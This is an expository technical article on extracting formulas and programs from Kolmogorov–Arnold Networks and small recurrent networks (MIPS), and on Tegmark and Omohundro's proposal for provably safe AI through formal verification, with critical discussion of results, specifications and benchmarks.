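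Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with a [17,1,14] KAN of about 200 parameters. It predicted the signature correctly for 81.6% of test knots, compared with 78% for DeepMind's MLP, which had about 300,000 parameters. A group at Georgia Tech then found that an MLP with only 60 parameters reaches about 80%, which Liu and colleagues report in a later version of their paper. The KAN's result is therefore weaker evidence for KANs than it first seemed, because the problem didn't need a large network of either kind.

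The three inputs that matter are a real number $\lambda$ and the real and imaginary parts, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$, of a complex number $\mu$. The paper labels its formulas with letters.

| Formula | Correct | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| A: $\dfrac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2}$ | 83.1% | Mathematicians, guided by DeepMind's network |
| D: nested exponentials with a sine, a tangent and an arctangent inside | 84.0% | Automatic conversion of a [3,2,1] KAN |
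| E, rescaled to have the same numerator as A: $\dfrac{\lambda\mu_r}{1.27\mu_r^2+0.74\mu_i^2+0.65\mu_i}$ | 82.8% | A [3,2,1] KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials |
| F: a quadratic in $\mu_r$ divided by a quadratic in $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$, without $\mu_i$ | 77.8% | Two KANs, one for the numerator and one for the denominator |

D is the most accurate formula, with values that track those of A almost perfectly (the squared correlation is 0.997), but it is the least useful because nobody would guess A from looking at it. E and F are readable because people told the program that the answer was a fraction. For E, Liu and colleagues assumed a ratio of polynomials and fitted the trained KAN to that form. For F, they trained the two halves separately and did the division by hand.

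Even E lacks the geometric meaning that A has as the real part of $\lambda/\mu$. A equals this real part because the two squares in its denominator have equal weight. In E, the weights are 1.27 and 0.74, and there is an extra term in $\mu_i$. A mathematician might still get from E to A, but would have to suspect that the unequal weights were errors.

Liu and colleagues also looked for relations among all 18 quantities without choosing one to predict. They trained 200 networks with different random starts and penalty strengths, which fell into three groups, each suggesting a different relation. The first was the relation for the signature, and the second was true by definition. In the third, the curves suggested that two quantities were proportional, but a plot of the data showed a known inequality between them. Liu and colleagues write that they "have not discovered anything new yet".

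These runs produced different relations, which need not contradict each other. KANs can also represent the same function differently in different runs, as with the two identities they learned for multiplication. Someone who trains a KAN only once may therefore miss a relation or get an awkward form of it.

### A boundary that is 99% right

A second application comes from physics. In some materials whose structure never exactly repeats, electrons at certain energies stay trapped in one region while others spread through the whole material. Physicists want a formula for the boundary between the two cases. In one model, where $E$ is the energy, $\lambda$ is the strength of the non-repeating pattern and $\alpha$ controls its shape, the exact boundary is

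$$\alpha E+2\lambda-2=0.$$

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to classify simulated states as trapped or spread out. Most of the learned curves looked straight or quadratic, so they allowed only those two kinds and converted the network. Scaled so that $\lambda$ has the coefficient 2, as in the true formula, the result was

$$0.933\,\alpha E+2\lambda-2.413+0.067E^2+0.029E+0.157\alpha^2+0.040\alpha=0,$$

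which classifies 99.0% of states correctly.

The KAN's formula is still wrong. When $\alpha=0$, the true boundary is at $\lambda=1$ for every energy $E$, but the formula puts it at $2.413/2\approx1.21$ when $E=0$ and at 0.96 when $E=2.5$. These errors barely lower the accuracy, because only states between the two boundaries are misclassified.

The paper suggests crossing out small terms and rounding the coefficients, which should bring a user close to the true answer. Whether this works depends on how the equation is scaled, which the paper doesn't discuss. Multiplying the whole equation by a nonzero number doesn't move the boundary, but it can change the formula you get after rounding. If $\lambda$ has the coefficient 2, as above, the other coefficients round to exactly the true formula. If $\alpha E$ has the coefficient 1, which seems just as natural, rounding gives $\alpha E+2\lambda-3=0$,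 and the boundary at $\alpha=E=0$ moves to $\lambda=1.5$. Testing both formulas on the data would probably show that the second is wrong, but the user has to think of both.

A harder model has the boundary $E+e^p-\lambda\cosh p=0$, where $p$ sets how quickly the coupling between sites decays with distance. Even the true formula classifies only 98.6% of the states correctly, and the KAN scored 98.4% before it was converted to a formula. The loss therefore can't drop to machine precision, which was the check that confirmed the formula in the KAN paper's main demonstration.

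A wrong formula can even score higher than one with the correct function. Automatic conversion gave a long formula with sines, arctangents and an exponential, which scored 97.1%. A simpler one, with $p$ inside a sine and a hyperbolic tangent, scored 97.7%. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct function for $p$, $\cosh$, the score was just under 97%, so a user who chose by score alone would have rejected it.

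Liu and colleagues present KANs as a tool for people to work with on small scientific problems. They say a KAN is unlikely to give the correct answer straight away but "will always return something useful", which the user can then improve. They also argue that scientists in different fields disagree about which functions are simple, so a tool that lets the user decide is better than a fully automatic one.

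This is a good answer to the poor results on images and audio, since the paper never recommended KANs for those, but a weaker answer to the problems with formulas. If the user has to supply the right idea, the result depends on what the user knows. In both the knot and the electron examples, the researchers already had the correct formula to compare with.

### Building named functions into the training

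In the standard method, the user tries to match each curve to a known function only after training, and may not find one that fits. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) shows a KAN with a multiplication node that fits $\sin(x)/x$ accurately using curves that resemble neither $\sin x$ nor $1/x$. The standard method also matches each curve separately, ignoring the effect on the rest of the network.

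S2KAN builds every curve from a set of named functions, simple waves and a spline. Each item has a gate that training can open or close, and each open gate adds to the loss. A named function adds one unit, while a spline adds one unit for each of its adjustable numbers, so the network keeps a spline only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

Bagrow and Bongard measure success by "symbolic fidelity", the share of a network's active curves that a short sum of named functions can match. On data on concrete strength, a single named function matched 78% of the curves in S2KAN to within 1%, compared with none in the ordinary KAN. S2KAN used 61 curves instead of 448, but its predictions were slightly worse, with a typical error of 5.3 megapascals instead of 4.9.

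However, S2KAN's predictions were more realistic about aging. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages, but the ordinary KAN predicted a clear loss of strength at some point for 64% of the recipes, compared with 9% for S2KAN. The two methods also use different loss functions, so the named functions may not explain all of the improvement.

Symbolic fidelity scores each curve separately rather than measuring how often a method finds the right formula. Bagrow and Bongard note that a network with a perfect score can still produce a cumbersome expression. In one test, S2KAN shut off every curve and failed completely, yet it scored 100% by convention because no active curves were left to score.

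On ten standard test formulas, each tried with three network shapes, S2KAN's fidelity was at least as high as the ordinary KAN's in every comparison. But S2KAN reached the target accuracy in only 23 of the 30 cases, compared with 29 for the ordinary KAN. It did worst on $\sin(x^2)\cos(x)-1$, where the largest network's results varied widely between random starts.

Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, go further and do without splines. Each unit in their network starts with a mixture of named functions, and training gradually forces it to settle on one. On $x^2$, the network chose a straight line followed by a square, which is correct, and it continued to fit well outside the range of the training data. The second test was

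$$\frac{\sin(3x)}{1+x^2}+0.4\cos(5x).$$

Here the network picked sine, cosine and $1/(1+x^2)$, which all appear in the correct formula, but it combined them with other functions into an approximation that was off by about 0.8%. Faroughi and colleagues suggest using the method to choose functions for another program that searches for equations. That seems reasonable, since finding the right functions is easier than finding the whole formula.

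KANs have recovered exact formulas in a more favourable setting. Minabutdinov and Cheridito (2025), in *Deep Legendre Transform*, use them to compute Legendre transforms, which physicists use to switch between descriptions of a system, for example from entropy to temperature. For a smooth convex function $f$ of one variable, the transform $f^*$ satisfies

$$f^*(f'(x))=x\,f'(x)-f(x).$$

Anyone who knows $f$ can therefore pick a value of $x$ and compute an exact training example for $f^*$, even without a formula for $f^*$. This also works with several variables.

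The researchers tried three functions of two variables and allowed polynomials up to the third degree, exponentials and logarithms. For $x_1^2+x_2^2$, the KAN returned $0.25y_1^2+0.25y_2^2$, which is exactly right. For $x_1\log x_1+x_2\log x_2$, it returned $0.37e^{y_1}+0.37e^{y_2}$, where 0.37 is $1/e$ to two decimals. For $-\log x_1-\log x_2$, it returned

$$-\log(-0.70y_1)-\log(-6.09y_2)-0.56.$$

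The correct answer is $-\log(-y_1)-\log(-y_2)-2$. The two formulas agree up to rounding, although they look different. If you take the factors 0.70 and 6.09 out of the logarithms, the constants add up to −2.01.

These problems suit a KAN unusually well. The data had no noise, the library contained the right functions, and each answer is a sum of one-variable functions, so a single layer of curves is enough. The formula linking $f$ and $f^*$ also lets the user check a candidate without knowing the answer, which the knot and electron data did not allow.

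## From a trained network to a proved program

Tegmark wants to use these methods to make AI safe, as well as to help scientists find formulas. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that powerful AI should run only as code that comes with a mathematical proof of its safety. They call this the only way to guarantee human control.

### The proposal

The proofs would come from formal verification, which means proving by machine-checked logic that a program meets a written specification on every allowed input. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps:

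1. Discover the algorithm or knowledge that the task requires. Machine learning already does this better than people for tasks such as translation.
2. Write a specification. People should keep control of this step, with help from AI.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that it does.

One proposed strategy is to have a language model write the code directly. Another is to have an AI study a trained network and extract the algorithm from it, which would automate mechanistic interpretability.

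In both cases the code replaces the network. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily, and they argue that nothing is lost by giving up the network once it has finished learning. Networks learn well because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the error, so training can improve them gradually. You can't improve a Python program that way, but a finished algorithm no longer needs improving. This argument assumes that an equally efficient program exists, as it does for addition. But a language model also stores a vast number of facts in its weights, and any code that replaced it would have to store them too.

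People would have to trust only the specification and the program that checks the proof. They wouldn't have to trust the AI that finds the proof, or even understand the proof. Proofs are easy to check even though they are hard to find, and a checker for one proof system, MetaMath, takes about 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't mention AI Feynman or BIMT, and KANs appeared a year later. All three could help with extraction. BIMT can separate a network's parts, symbolification can turn a KAN's curves into named functions, and AI Feynman can find a formula for a table of inputs and outputs. None of them produces a specification or a proof. Liu and colleagues present BIMT and KANs mainly as tools for interpretability and science. Michaud, Liao and colleagues make the link to provable safety explicit in *Opening the AI black box* (2024), where they name provably safe AI as their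 ultimate goal and call their own method "merely a modest first attempt".

### How MIPS extracts a program

That method is MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which converts a small trained recurrent network into Python code. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a short list of numbers, the hidden state, as its memory. At step $i$ it computes

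$$h_i=f(h_{i-1},x_i),\qquad y_i=g(h_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $h_i$ the hidden state and $y_i$ the output, and $f$ and $g$ are small MLPs. In binary addition, the network receives one bit of each number per step, lowest bits first, and must output one bit of the sum.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. At each size, it trains five networks from different random starts and accepts the size if at least one gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples. For addition, a memory of two numbers is enough.

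Next, MIPS simplifies the weights. As in a KAN, later weights can undo what earlier ones do to the internal values, so trained weights usually look random. MIPS looks for an equivalent set of weights in which the numbers in memory interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For example, the program it extracts for summing the last five inputs stores those inputs and adds them up, whereas the program extracted without this step has lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`.

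The third step turns the hidden states into bits or integers. When Michaud and colleagues ran the adder on many examples, its 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Two bits have four possible values, so MIPS treats each cluster as a pair of bits. It tries all 24 ways of matching clusters to pairs and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This won't scale far, since four bits would allow about 21 trillion ways. For integers, MIPS looks for values that lie on an evenly spaced grid. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 more than a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

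The network is now a lookup table that gives the next state for each state and input. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. For bits it compares several logical formulas. For integers it tries a linear formula and then AI Feynman's brute-force solver. In the adder, one hidden bit turns out to be the output and the other the carry. If $b$ is the carry and $c$ and $d$ are the two input bits, the program computes

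$$\text{output}=b\oplus c\oplus d,\qquad \text{next carry}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b+c+d>1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. To add 3 and 1, it reads 1,1,0 and 1,0,0. The first step outputs 0 and carries 1, the second does the same, and the third outputs 1, which gives 0,0,1, or 4. This is the ordinary way to add with a carry, and the network learned it from examples alone.

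### What MIPS could not extract

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the figure measures how often extraction works once a network has learned its task.

GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS missed, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The baseline dates from January 2024, and newer models have long overtaken it. The comparison also favoured MIPS, because GPT-4 Turbo got three tries at guessing the rule from lists of ten numbers, while each network trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 sequences at a time. Michaud and colleagues say their benchmark can't show that MIPS is better than a language model, only that it can solve some tasks a language model misses.

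Nineteen of the 32 successes are simple programs that only add, subtract and copy numbers. MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but failed in bases 3 to 7, where the same carrying method works. A correct program also isn't always easy to read. For the logical AND of two bits, MIPS produced an expression with six clauses, although `c and d` would be enough.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. The first is noise in the hidden states, which puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table. A person may still see the intended rule, but no exact formula fits the table. The second is continuous computation, as in the task of saying which number has appeared most often so far. The network stores information for this task in continuous variables, but MIPS is designed for networks that move between a limited number of distinct states. Michaud and colleagues think both problems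 can probably be fixed. However, these are tiny networks doing exact tasks, and a network trained on photographs or text would probably have more noise and more continuous computation.

### What the proof of the adder establishes

Michaud and colleagues verified one extracted program, the adder, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true before and after the code runs, and the verifier tries to prove it. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users often have to supply hints such as loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop.

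The researchers translated the Python adder into Dafny and wrote these hints by hand. The main hint is that the carry is 1 if both previous input bits were 1, or if exactly one was 1 and the output bit was 0. Dafny checks that if this holds before one pass through the loop, it holds before the next, and therefore throughout. It then proves that the result equals the sum from Dafny's built-in addition.

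The paper's main text describes this as a proof for "*any* binary numbers", but the Dafny code accepts only inputs of exactly ten bits. Testing all 1,048,576 possible pairs on an ordinary computer would give the same guarantee, so the proof mainly demonstrates the method.

People could take such a proof to support three different claims:

- The code meets its specification.
- The code behaves like the network.
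- The specification captures what people want.

The Dafny proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and it covers the hand-made translation rather than the Python program itself.

The evidence that the code behaves like the network comes from samples. MIPS accepts a formula from the brute-force solver after checking it on 100 data points, and it tests the network itself on random batches, so rounding weights and grouping states could change the behaviour on a rare input without anyone noticing.

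Even for addition, the specification may not be what people want. Ten bits can represent numbers up to 1,023, and the adder drops the final carry, so it computes 1,023 + 1 = 0. Dafny's ten-bit addition does the same, so the proof succeeds. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a later project with Tegmark, includes an addition task whose specification requires the exact sum for inputs of any length, which the MIPS adder would fail.

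Tegmark and Omohundro reasonably reply that the code needn't match the network, because it is meant to replace it. If the network makes a rare mistake and the code doesn't, the difference is an improvement. This reply is enough for the adder, whose specification fixes every output, but it is weaker when the specification covers only safety. A program that does nothing will never leak a password, so proving the extracted code safe doesn't show that it is useful. That depends on how much of the network's skill survived, which people would have to test in the usual way. The reply also doesn't help anyone who wants to keep running the network.

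### From rounded formulas and language models to proofs

Formulas from KANs usually contain fitted constants, which can be wrong, as in the formula for trapped electrons. No proof could have made that formula the true law, and high agreement with samples proves nothing about the remaining inputs.

Even when a formula's constants are rounded, one can prove that its output stays within certain limits, or that it differs from a reference formula by at most some amount over a whole region. Researchers have also started to verify KANs without converting them to formulas. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) is one example, and it cites an earlier KAN with certified monotonicity, meaning that the output can't fall as a chosen input rises. Such a guarantee would have ruled out the ordinary KAN's predictions that concrete loses strength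 as it ages.

Language is much harder, since nobody knows a short formula for which word comes next, or a specification for a good answer. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a "Discrete Transformer", a variant of the network type behind current language models that was designed for this purpose. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses a language model to write Python programs that imitate attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a network draws on. The researchers could replace a substantial fraction of the heads with these programs without changing the network's behaviour much. That is more than MIPS attempted, but the programs are approximations, and the rest of the model remains a neural network.

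*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about such replacements. The researchers replaced two attention heads in GPT-2, an early language model, with programs, then trained the model further until it behaved exactly as required on their task. But removing both programs didn't change the full model's decisions on the task, so the programs didn't explain its behaviour. Presumably, other parts of the network had learned to do the task during the extra training.

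Researchers can instead leave the network as it is and prove things about it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes two ways of doing this, one of which uses an interpretation of a network to prove a lower limit on its accuracy. Both still work only on small models.

### Objections to provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper answers several objections, including that full automation of programming and proof will take decades. They replied that AI had already beaten many such forecasts, and later events have supported them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that the company's AI, Claude, had taken 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem.

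Another objection is that people can't verify something as complicated as a powerful AI. The reply is that the AI finds the proof and a simple program checks it. Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point in *Prediction* about language models that invent nonsense. If a proof is invalid, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The objection about specifications is more serious, because nobody knows how to state "don't harm humans" formally. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that we can gain plenty from proving properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even that property doesn't rule out a thief with a stolen password. Their reply is a fair case for starting now, but it defends a smaller goal than control of superintelligent AI.

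Proofs about the physical world also need a model of that world. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They think that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but points out that verified systems can still have bugs. Tegmark and Omohundro partly accept this, since they list errors in models of physical hardware as an open problem.

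Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proof is the *only* path seems weaker. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is right in principle, because one could check every state. But one gigabyte of memory has about two to the power of eight billion states, and the shortest proof of a true property may be too long for anyone to find. A system without a known proof may therefore still be safe. They would answer that nobody could be sure of it, which is true but doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

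### AI that writes and proves the code itself

Bursuc and colleagues test the other strategy, in which a language model writes the code directly. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in the languages Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean (which mathematicians also use for proofs). The model must write both the program and its proof. For most tasks it gets five attempts and receives the error messages between them.

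| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The researchers also inspected a sample of the successes by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. So for roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but did not establish what the benchmark's creators intended.

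Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that such small, self-contained tasks don't fully reflect real verified software, where a proof may depend on large libraries.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a later project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs are about the compiled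 machine code, so they don't depend on a hand translation like the one for the MIPS adder, though they still rely on a model of the processor and the operating system.

"Doesn't crash" is a modest specification, because a library that always returned the wrong answer could meet it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also proved the stronger claim that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. During the project, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

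For tasks like those in the MIPS benchmark, this makes extraction largely unnecessary. A current language model could surely write an adder and prove it correct without taking a network apart. Michaud and colleagues' best argument for MIPS is that it doesn't learn from human code and so might find new algorithms. That remains possible, but the tasks on their list are familiar, and the adder MIPS found was already known.

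Extraction could still be useful where a network has learned a rule that nobody has written down, as DeepMind's network had for the knot signature. A language model would have to discover such a rule before it could write code for it, and a trained network may be the best place to look. The two strategies can also work together. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, a language model writes code that describes parts of another network.
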